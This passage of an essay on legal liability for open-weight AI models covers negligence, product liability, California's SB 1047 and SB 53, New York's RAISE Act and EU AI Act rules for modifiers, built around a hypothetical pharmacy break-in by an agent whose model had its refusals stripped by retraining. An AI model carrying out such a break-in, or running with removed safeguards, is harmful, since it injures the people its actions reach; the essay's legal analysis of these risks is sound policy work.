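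The customer must next show that the lab breached this duty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a formula that some scholars use and others dispute: conduct is negligent if the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the expected benefit (P × L > B). Lawyers can also use this arithmetic to compare the cost of a single precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose testing a tampered copy of the model would cost the lab $2 million, including delay, and cut the chance of a $500 million cyberattack from 3 percent to 2 percent. The test would reduce the expected loss by $5 million (0.01 × $500 million), which is more than it costs, so skipping it would be negligent under this formula.

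In practice, nobody knows these probabilities so precisely. A jury would look at whether the lab tested the model with its safeguards removed, what it found, and why it published the weights instead of offering limited access. It could also weigh the benefits of openness. Outside researchers often need the weights to study a model's internal workings, and open models can reduce the power of a few large companies.

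A lab couldn't excuse itself by saying its model was too unpredictable to make safe. Ramakrishnan thinks that defense would invite punitive damages, because the lab could have chosen not to release the model. He found no developer that had used this defense in a lawsuit over a model's own dangerous behavior. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a ChatGPT user's suicide, OpenAI instead answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions.

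Testing helps show that a lab took care, but a bad result can also hurt the lab in court by showing that it knew about the danger. A lab that thinks only about its legal exposure may therefore prefer not to test. For this reason, Ramakrishnan argues that liability can't replace regulation that makes sure developers investigate the risks.

### Causation and the people in between

The customer must also connect the lab's carelessness to the break-in. If the agent had used a model on the lab's servers, the lab's logs might include its requests. With an open model, the lab has no such record. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives labs a perverse reason to prefer the riskier kind of release. Investigators who seized the operator's copy might be able to trace it to the original model, but Casper and colleagues describe finding reliable ways to do so as an open problem.

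Even then, the customer has to show that proper care would have changed the outcome. Judge Guido Calabresi made this easier for some claimants in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 appeal. Under his rule, a jury may infer that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it raised the chance of that kind of accident. This would help a customer who can't prove what a skipped test would have revealed.

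A lab might argue that the operator would otherwise have downloaded another company's model. This may be the lab's best defense when several open models have similar abilities, but it would be much weaker for a lab that was the first to publish a model with a new and dangerous ability.

The lab would also blame the modifier and the operator, who both acted deliberately. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer with weak safeguards should be able to use a user's circumvention of them as a defense only if the attack was sophisticated. That proposal concerns users who trick a model with clever prompts. If it were applied to open weights, the defense would rarely protect the lab that published them, because removing their safeguards takes only modest technical skill.

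Existing law can lead to the same result. Under the Restatement, a third party's crime doesn't release the defendant if the likelihood of that crime made the defendant's conduct careless. Stripping safeguards from open models is so common that a lab can hardly say it didn't expect the modifier's retraining. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, expect developers to reply that the law can't require safeguards that nobody can remove, because building them is impossible. The customer can answer that the lab knew this and should therefore have held back this model.

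A release isn't careless just because the developer could foresee some misuse, though. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice uses the lessons to rob a crypto wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable just for making the model available. He also imagines a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis. The university may be liable, but the developer shouldn't be unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. The pharmacy customer's claim is clearly stronger than the claims in these examples only if the original model was unusually good at breaking into computers and the lab knew or should have known it.

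### Product liability: weights, gifts and defects

A product liability claim may be easier to prove, but it applies only to products and only to defendants in the business of selling or otherwise distributing them.

American courts still disagree about whether software counts as a product, a question the European Union has settled by legislation. An early-stage ruling in *Garcia* treated a chatbot as a product, and a Missouri appeals court did the same for Lyft's ride-hailing app in 2025. In 2023, a California court refused to treat social media platforms as products, although it let negligence claims proceed. *Garcia* is the closest of these cases to a model release, but Character Technologies ran its chatbot as a finished service. Weights do nothing until somebody supplies a computer and the software to run them, so a court could follow *Garcia* and still decide that weights alone are not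 a product.

It is also uncertain whether a free release legally counts as distribution. A business that gives a product away to promote something else can be a commercial distributor, so a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its other services might qualify. Ramakrishnan thinks that is arguable, but that a release with no commercial motive almost certainly falls outside product liability.

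| What the lab does | Product liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to a chatbot it runs | Applies if the chatbot is a product | Applies |
| Publishes weights to promote its business | Arguable | Applies, unless a court makes an exception |
| Publishes weights with no commercial motive | Almost certainly doesn't apply | Applies, unless a court makes an exception |
| Stores unpublished weights carelessly, and a thief misuses them | Doesn't apply | Applies, though courts sometimes make exceptions |

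Courts could extend product liability to every free release, but Ramakrishnan warns that this would reach too many people. The rules cover everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who put a free model into a free app could then be liable for a defect that only the lab could have found.

If the customer gets past these obstacles, the next issue is whether the model was defective. Under California's jury instructions, once the claimant shows that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the defendant has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost. Evidence such as the filtering experiment would be relevant here.

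The lab would argue that the modifier changed the product. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a manufacturer must design against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* adds that manufacturers generally aren't responsible for misuse or later changes they couldn't reasonably foresee. Removing safeguards is common enough to be reasonably foreseeable, so that argument would not excuse the lab.

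A rule about component parts might serve the original developer better. The legal scholar Bryan Choi explains in *Tainted Source Code* (2025) that suppliers of a sound, standard part usually aren't liable when another company adapts it and the finished product is dangerous. This rule fits the university's diagnostic model well, but it fits the pharmacy case less well because the modifier removed a restraint from a model that could already write break-in software.

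Overall, negligence seems to suit open-weight releases better than product liability does. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability directs jurors' attention to the finished product rather than to the procedures for making and testing it. If a lab that releases open weights is at fault, the fault will often lie in those procedures and in the decision to publish.

### Choi's comparison with charitable immunity

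Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that people who assume open-source AI is immune from liability are relying on a discredited theory, that it's unfair to sue someone over a gift. Many people feel this way, and Choi takes the argument seriously, but shows that American law has already tried it with charities. In 1876 Massachusetts adopted a rule that charities could not be sued for the harm they caused, and about forty states eventually had such a rule. From the 1940s onward most of them abandoned it, partly because charities could by then buy insurance and partly because judges saw no reason why a charity's good works should excuse the harm it caused.

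After charitable immunity declined, lawmakers worried that businesses would stop giving food away. California passed a law to protect food donors in 1977, and every state had one within about ten years. None of these laws gave complete immunity. California's, for example, doesn't protect a donor who is grossly negligent or willfully causes harm. In 1996, Congress added a national law that protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith.

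This history is good evidence against the claim that openness alone rules out liability. It also weakens the common argument that open-source licenses offer software "as is", because that term is an agreement between the lab and the people who use its model, and the pharmacy's customer never agreed to it.

But the comparison doesn't show that the lab was at fault. A charity that serves spoiled food gives away something already bad. The modifier altered the lab's model after its release, which is closer to a stranger poisoning the food on its way to the table. The food laws also protect donors more than Choi's conclusion might suggest, because a donor who is careless but not grossly negligent isn't liable. A legislature could apply the same gross-negligence standard to AI developers who release models without a commercial purpose, and keep ordinary negligence for companies.

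### Judging each component separately

Nobel and colleagues object to calling a whole AI system "open" or "closed". They divide it into eight components, including the data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and performance records. Each can be more or less open, with different effects on safety. For example, outsiders can check a lab's work if it publishes its test results, but a lab that publishes the weights of a dangerous model permanently loses control of them.

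Nobel and colleagues argue that current law rewards the wrong choice, because the least reversible kind of release may carry the lowest legal risk. Suppose one lab publishes a model's weights with no documentation, while another keeps its weights private and publishes its failed safety tests. The second lab has given future claimants a record of what it knew. The first can say that it had no control over later use and that nobody can prove which of many later changes caused the harm.

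That seems right for purely financial losses, where the duty of care is narrow. It is less convincing for physical injuries, because a lab can't reverse a release and so has more reason to take care beforehand. A claimant could also use the lab's lack of documentation as evidence that it hadn't done the testing.

Nobel and colleagues would have the law penalize reckless distribution of high-risk components while protecting developers who publish the information outsiders need for an audit. People who deploy open models might have a duty to read the available documentation, with stricter expectations for riskier uses. This approach would be more precise than one rule for all open AI, but a court couldn't judge the components entirely separately. Publishing weights may be harmless for a weak model and dangerous for a strong one, and Nobel and colleagues acknowledge that the openness of each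 component affects the others. They also warn that courts might treat some published components as speech protected by the First Amendment.

### The case for looking downstream

Some people would place most of the responsibility on those who put a model to use. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, has argued that only applications built for particular needs should lead to liability, not the base models underneath them. In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, a free program for running websites, takes a more moderate view and argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls. A model may write a command to delete a database, but the people who built the agent decide whether that command can run, needs a person's approval, or can be undone. If somebody uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website, he says, the site's owner is responsible, not the Drupal project.

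This is a sound reason to start with the operator in the pharmacy case, who could have kept the agent away from live records. But by the essay's own account, the lab controls training, testing and the decision to release, so it remains responsible for those choices. The comparison with Drupal is also limited. When Drupal's volunteers publish a fix for a security flaw, most site owners want to install it, but a person who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards doesn't want them restored.

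Another objection is that lawsuits would do more harm than good. *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) argued that liability for downstream harm would fall hardest on open developers, and that there was little evidence that open models added much risk beyond closed models and existing technology. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, warns that AI companies may be unable to get liability insurance, and that the richest could manage without it but new competitors might not. FAI's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) argues that American innovation has often flourished where liability is limited, citing COVID vaccines and SpaceX launches as examples.

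The worry about small developers is justified, because the cost of defending a lawsuit could ruin a university group or a few volunteers even if they won. The argument about evidence has weakened since 2023, as open models have become far more capable. FAI's examples show that limits on liability can be useful, but in both cases the developers received a specific waiver. The examples therefore support asking lawmakers for protection, but they don't give courts a reason to assume it already exists.

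Negligence law already partly addresses these concerns. Ramakrishnan rejects a general rule of strict liability for misuse because developers would bear all the costs of a technology whose benefits go largely to other people. Under negligence, a lab that took reasonable care owes nothing. He also notes that judges can dismiss weak claims early, which would reduce litigation costs but not eliminate them.

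### The 2026 debate over restricting open models

Liability applies after somebody has been hurt. In 2026 Americans also argued about whether the government should stop some open models from spreading. Many of the most capable open models are now Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities.

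That month Axios reported that Trump administration officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarizes the options as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. The Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have effectively required Americans to get a license to use their technology.

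More than 230 companies and organizations signed a letter defending open weights. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

The founder of Drupal proposed that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition is hard to meet if a similar model is already available from another country. This condition also resembles the lab's argument in the pharmacy case that the operator would have used a different model.

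By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over these concerns. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes a narrower response of purchasing bans, efforts to strengthen American open models, and technical measures by companies to stop rivals from copying their models. A broader ban would be hard to enforce. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after weights are public, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

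If the pharmacy agent had used a Chinese model, the customer might win in an American court but struggle to collect from a lab with no assets in the United States. American labs could then bear most of the liability for open releases while Americans kept downloading foreign models. The customer would have a better chance of collecting from a company with assets there, such as the one that hosted the agent, but would have to prove that company's own fault.

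## California's SB 1047 and the duties proposed for developers of open models

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener about catastrophes that the most expensive AI models might cause. The bill tried to settle in advance much of what a jury in a negligence case decides after an injury, namely what care a lab should have taken. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so no court has applied it. But it divided duties between the lab that trains a model and the people who later modify it, and did so more precisely than the state laws that followed.

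### Covered models and their derivatives

The bill used the same definitions for open and closed models. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, costing more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A state agency could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that favor open models, noted in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that no openly available model had yet used that much computing.

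A "covered model derivative" could be an exact copy of a covered model, a copy modified without fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned within certain limits, or a copy combined with other software, such as a harness.

The duties concerned "critical harm". One example was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Another was harm on the same scale from a model that, with little supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The break-in at the pharmacy, which put one person in hospital, falls far below this level.

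### When a fine-tuner became the developer

Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that involved. Nathan Calvin, who was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a person who spent less would have had no obligations. He adds that only a modifier's own work would have counted toward the threshold, so nobody would have taken on duties because of fine-tuning that an earlier, unknown person had done.

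The threshold for taking over liability went through several versions. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that under the May 2024 text, a company could have altered another company's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it. An amendment then set the threshold at 25 percent of the computing used to train the original model, a change the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called "the big fix" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

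The final text used a fixed number instead, which gives a different result for larger models. Three times 10^25 operations is 30 percent of the computing behind the smallest covered model, but only 3 percent for a model trained with 10^27. A modifier could therefore have taken over responsibility for a very large model after contributing a small part of its training. (The European Union later chose a proportion, one third.)

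Supporters understood the original developer to remain responsible after smaller changes, and Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* says so directly, but the bill's wording didn't clearly establish this. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

| Size of the fine-tuning | Supporters' reading | Literal reading |
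|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | A derivative; the original developer answers for it | Not a derivative |
| Over $10 million, but within the limit on operations | A derivative; the original developer answers for it | The same |
| Above the limit on operations, but $10 million or less | A derivative; the original developer answers for it | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model |
| Above both thresholds | A new covered model; the fine-tuner answers for it | The same |

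The first row matters most. Brookings reports that people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, about a four-millionth of the $10 million threshold. The third row would have mattered more each year because Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by 2027.

The problem probably arose in August 2024, when legislators added the $10 million figure to protect small modifiers. The July version that Foley & Lardner (2024) describes limited fine-tuned derivatives only by the amount of computing. A court might have avoided the literal result by treating the dollar figure as part of the description of the threshold. It might also have found that a modified copy became a derivative again once someone combined it with other software.

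### What the original developer owed

Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety plan and publish it, though it could redact parts. The plan had to include tests of whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to explain how those tests accounted for later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning, removing safeguards and giving the model tools. The tests had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model. The original developer therefore kept some responsibility for large modifications, although whoever made one also became a developer.

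The bill required a developer to assess, before release, whether its model could cause or "materially enable" critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to give the model and its derivatives appropriate safeguards, and to ensure that the actions of each could be traced back to it as far as reasonably possible. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

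The lab would not have been liable for everything done with a derivative, because an August amendment excluded harms that the developer's own work had neither caused nor materially enabled. In Calvin's example, the original developer would not be liable for harm done by a criminal who makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. This is close to the lab's argument in the pharmacy case that the operator would otherwise have used another company's model.

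Only the state's attorney general could sue under the bill, and could recover damages as well as penalties. The penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones, so a lab that had spent $100 million could have faced penalties of up to $10 million and then $30 million. The penalties applied only if a violation had harmed a person or property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The injury didn't have to be a critical harm. If the lab had illegally skipped its tests and this had led to the pharmacy break-in, the customer's week in hospital might have been enough for a penalty.

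The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the model. Without that provision, a developer could have released its weights under a license that made everyone who downloaded them accept the developer's liability.

### A shutdown duty limited by control

The bill would also have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The final text defined this as halting the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". The bill didn't define control. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that copies of released weights held by others are outside the developer's control, so the duty would not have covered them.

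The shutdown duty thus worked as a decentralization test. Under the bill, a lab could end its duty to shut down other people's copies of a model by publishing the weights, even though publishing them would make those copies impossible to stop. Mowshowitz calls this a special exemption for open models and warns that the practical danger remains. The lab still had to test the model and take reasonable care before releasing it. It therefore had to justify giving up control, which bZeroX did not have to do when it transferred its trading business to a DAO.

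The bill also required large cloud companies to be able to shut down the computers of any customer who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. This might have stopped a large operation that used somebody else's weights, but the operator in the pharmacy case would have rented far too little capacity for the requirement to apply.

### The objections and the amendments

The AI Alliance wrote its statement about an earlier draft, which required developers to be able to stop a model and all its derivatives. It pointed out that nobody can do this once others have downloaded the weights. Meta's Llama 3 already had more than 600 derivatives on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The alliance asked legislators to limit developers' duties to cases where they had control.

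Legislators accepted this for the shutdown duty in two steps. Brookings explains that an amendment of 20 June limited the duty for derivatives to those the developer controlled, but still applied it to "a covered model" without qualification. The August amendments corrected that. On 6 August, before the correction, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) warned in a commentary for Fortune that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. Some supporters called this a misrepresentation, but the text was then ambiguous enough to justify her concern.

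Accepting the alliance's request for every duty would have been a mistake, because a lab could then have escaped the whole bill by publishing its weights. The alliance had a better argument about testing. The earlier draft exempted models without hazardous capabilities, but it counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The alliance replied that hardly any model would qualify, because fine-tuning can add almost any capability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption. The final bill required reasonable care in testing. A lab could meet that standard by trying likely modifications, such as removing the model's refusals, without having to predict every possible one.

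Li also objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable for misuse, and that no developer can foresee every use. The final text didn't require such foresight, and the "budding coders" she worried about don't spend $100 million on training. Fortune (2024) reported a similar fear among the bill's critics, who included Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun, that developers would be held responsible for how customers modified their models. The August amendments lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care, which ordinary negligence law already requires.

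The amendments didn't remove Li's concern about access. Students and university researchers had no duties under the bill, but they depend on weights that large companies publish. If a company decided that publishing a model was too legally risky, they would still lose access to it. Supporters could answer that negligence law already creates some of that risk. Brookings adds that the bill would make open releases harder mainly when a jury thought it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions.

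### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone had deployed them in a risky setting.

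He didn't mention open models, derivatives or the shutdown duty in the message, so it is no evidence that he rejected how the bill divided responsibility. His first objection could even support stricter rules for modifiers, since a specialized model is often a cheap fine-tuned version of a general one. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. After the veto, he convened a group of experts to propose such rules.

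### What survives in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the group's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, describes a "light-touch" bill that required large developers to explain how they managed catastrophic risks, without setting standards for them to meet. Making a model available for copying or modification counted as deployment under the draft, so publishing weights would have triggered its reporting duties. The committee proposed that developers be required to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control, but not to keep that ability.

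According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the version that passed that September requires the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

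| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Be able to shut down copies under the developer's control | Yes | No |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
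| Test for dangers from outsiders' modifications | Yes | No specific duty |

SB 53 has no category for derivative models. When a developer modifies its own model, it counts the extra computing toward the model's total and may have to publish a new report. An outsider who fine-tunes the model has no duties under the law unless their own training exceeds 10^26 operations, more than three times the fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047. The original developer has to describe how it manages catastrophic risk and might discuss outsiders' modifications in that description, but the law doesn't make it responsible for them.

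New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought it close to SB 53. The act's duties were scheduled to take effect in January 2027.

Neither law would help the pharmacy's customer much. A published safety plan could be useful evidence in a negligence lawsuit if the lab hadn't followed it. But the modifier would have no duties under either law, and a lab could comply with SB 53 by accurately describing a plan that barely covered what happens after strangers retrain its model.

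### Federal liability bills

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change who pays after an injury. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A business that deploys a system would also count as its developer if it substantially modified the system. The test would depend on what the business changed and would set no minimum cost. A $2.50 change that removed every safeguard could qualify, although courts would have to decide what "substantially" means for a model's weights.

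Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect some developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. It wouldn't cover the pharmacy case, since the operator wasn't a professional advising a client. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its session ends in January 2027 will lapse.

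### Regulating the modifier or the original developer

Williams and colleagues, writing about the European Union and Britain, compare three ways to deal with modifications: putting duties on the modifier, making the original developer prepare for foreseeable changes, or relying on injury law and voluntary guidance. They expect that rules for original developers will be necessary and think rules for some modifiers may also become justified.

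Original developers are easier to regulate than modifiers because there are far fewer of them and most have money and staff. In 2025 Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Original developers also decide whether to publish the weights.

But a lab can't foresee every change, and most of the ways it could control people who modify its model depend on keeping the weights private. If it were legally responsible for every modification, it might stop publishing models. For an open model, the realistic duty is to test likely modifications before release and leave a margin of safety for the rest.

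People who modify a model know what they have changed, and rules that apply to them would let a regulator act against a dangerous version without going through the original lab. Small changes can have large effects. Williams and colleagues cite research on improvements made after a model's original training, which found that most of them raised test performance more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. A threshold based on spending, like SB 1047's, would miss many of these changes.

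Williams and colleagues therefore suggest starting with what the modifier knows. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier had either knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had another reason to think the risk had become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer or a large gain in a dangerous ability. Using a lot of computing power could be a further sign. Modifiers who met these conditions would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it.

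If the lab's model was regulated, this rule would cover the modifier in the pharmacy case, because the retraining deliberately removed the model's refusals. A hospital that adapted the same model to summarize patient records would usually have no new duties. But researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so the hospital might weaken them by accident and, if it didn't notice, might never register.

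The larger difficulty is that people with bad intentions won't register. Williams and colleagues compare their idea with aviation, where a company that modifies a certified aircraft needs approval for the effect on the whole plane. A regulator can ground an unapproved plane, but it can't recall a file that people have already copied. Registration would work better if model-sharing websites had to check for it, but Williams and colleagues leave that kind of regulation for further research.

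Relying on injury law would avoid burdening thousands of harmless modifiers, and courts can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw. But courts act only after someone has been hurt, and the victim has to obtain evidence that the lab or the modifier holds. Voluntary guidance could help courts decide what reasonable care involves, though careless modifiers could ignore it until someone sued them.

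The best rule probably depends on the kind of change. Someone who spends $10 million making a model more capable should take on a developer's duties, as SB 1047 provided. When someone knowingly removes a model's safeguards at little cost, it makes more sense to hold that person responsible, along with the lab if it carelessly released a model that was too dangerous without them. The pharmacy's customer could then sue the lab even if nobody ever found whoever removed the safeguards, but would still have to prove that the lab had been careless before it published the weights.

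## European Union rules: when the modifier of a model takes over responsibility

California's SB 1047 would have given some fine-tuners the duties of a developer, but it never became law. The European Union has a similar rule in force. Its 2024 AI Act puts duties on whoever provides a general-purpose model, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has published guidelines on when a modifier becomes the provider. Providers owe these duties to regulators. A separate directive on defective products determines who must compensate an injured person, and it divides responsibility between labs and modifiers differently.

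### What the provider of a model owes

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many kinds of software. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

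The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A lab in California that uploads a model's weights to a public website is a provider if Europeans can download them, even for free, and the release is part of a commercial activity. The website that hosts the file does not take on the lab's duties as provider.

Every provider must document how it built and tested its model, provide this documentation to the regulator on request, and give separate documentation to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there whom the authorities can contact.

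Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes this risk when training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's figure, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can contest the classification by showing that its model is much weaker than the most advanced ones. But the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to lift the classification, which makes sense for open models because anyone can remove their safeguards.

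### What the open-source exemption covers

The Act relieves providers of some open models of part of this work:

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the regulator | Exempt | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Exempt | Required |
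| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of training data | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports, security | Not applicable | Required |

The exemption exists because a provider that publishes its weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, has already disclosed much of what the documents would contain. Published weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the summary are still required.

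Unlike the decentralization tests in crypto law, these rules give the lab relief because it has given away information, and giving up control doesn't relieve it of the safety duties. The exemption for foreign providers is harder to justify on these grounds, since knowing a model's architecture doesn't help a regulator who needs someone to respond to inquiries.

A provider loses the exemption if its model has systemic risk, if the provider withholds the required information, or if the license doesn't let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A license limited to research doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to get separate permission. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, for example, requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The largest version of that model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so it would fall outside the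 exemption anyway. Licenses may still contain proportionate safety terms, such as a restriction on uses that seriously endanger the public.

Making money from the model can also end the exemption. The Commission's examples include charging businesses while academics use the model for free, requiring users to buy technical support, and offering the model only on the provider's own website alongside paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data generally counts as making money too, unless it serves only the model's security. A provider may sell optional services, such as a premium version, if the basic model remains free and open.

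### The one-third threshold

The Act doesn't specify when a person who modifies someone else's model becomes its provider. The Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The Commission made the threshold a proportion because training on the same new data takes more computing for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed number would treat identical changes differently. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the threshold now, but expects more to do so as people use more computing for fine-tuning.

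A modifier whose change is large enough to make them responsible for the modified model has to document only the change and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for the new version. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

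That reasoning suggests the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, but the guidelines don't specify who is responsible for them. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider is, except possibly when the modifier markets the new version under its own name. It advises labs to require modifiers by contract to report their changes and submit to audits. But a lab that publishes its weights doesn't know who modifies its model, and it could lose the open-source exemption if it restricts what they may change.

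The exception for names may be easier to avoid than it seems. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company should become the provider if it puts its own brand on a model, because it is asking the public to trust that brand. But they think an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid the rule. A modifier who posts a model under a pseudonym, as in the pharmacy case, would also avoid it, even without intending to.

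The guidelines aren't binding on providers. They set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A modification that falls between two laws

Suppose a lab trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Another company then spends $20 million to train it further with 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

| Question | Threshold | In the example | Answer |
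|---|---|---|---|
| Does EU law presume that the original has systemic risk? | More than 10^25 operations | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Does the modifier become the provider in the EU? | More than 4.0 × 10^25 (one third) | 3.5 × 10^25 (29 percent) | No |
| Would the original have been a covered model under SB 1047? | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | 1.2 × 10^26; cost unknown | Depends on the cost |
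| Would the modifier have become a developer under SB 1047? | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | 3.5 × 10^25; $20 million | Yes, if the original was covered |

The modifier therefore doesn't take over responsibility in the EU, although it appears to pass SB 1047's threshold. The SB 1047 result is uncertain because the original model may not have cost enough to be covered. At the price the modifier paid per operation, the lab's training run would have cost about $69 million, which is too little. The lab would have needed to pay at least 46 percent more per operation, which is plausible if it trained the model earlier, when computing was more expensive.

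The 29 percent also makes the result in the EU look more secure than it is. If the modifier can't be expected to know how much computing the lab used and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace the threshold with a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The modifier has used more than ten times that amount, so it would become the provider. Two companies could make the same change to the same model and have different duties because one of them knew more about how the lab trained it.

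The modifier may also have to estimate how much computation went into training the original model. For many language models, a common formula multiplies the number of parameters by the number of pieces of text in the training data, and then by six. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but the lab may not have disclosed how much text it used. The European Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error in estimates. If the modifier estimated the original at 1.0 × 10^26 operations, which is within that margin, the one-third threshold would be 3.3 × 10^25 and the modifier would exceed it.

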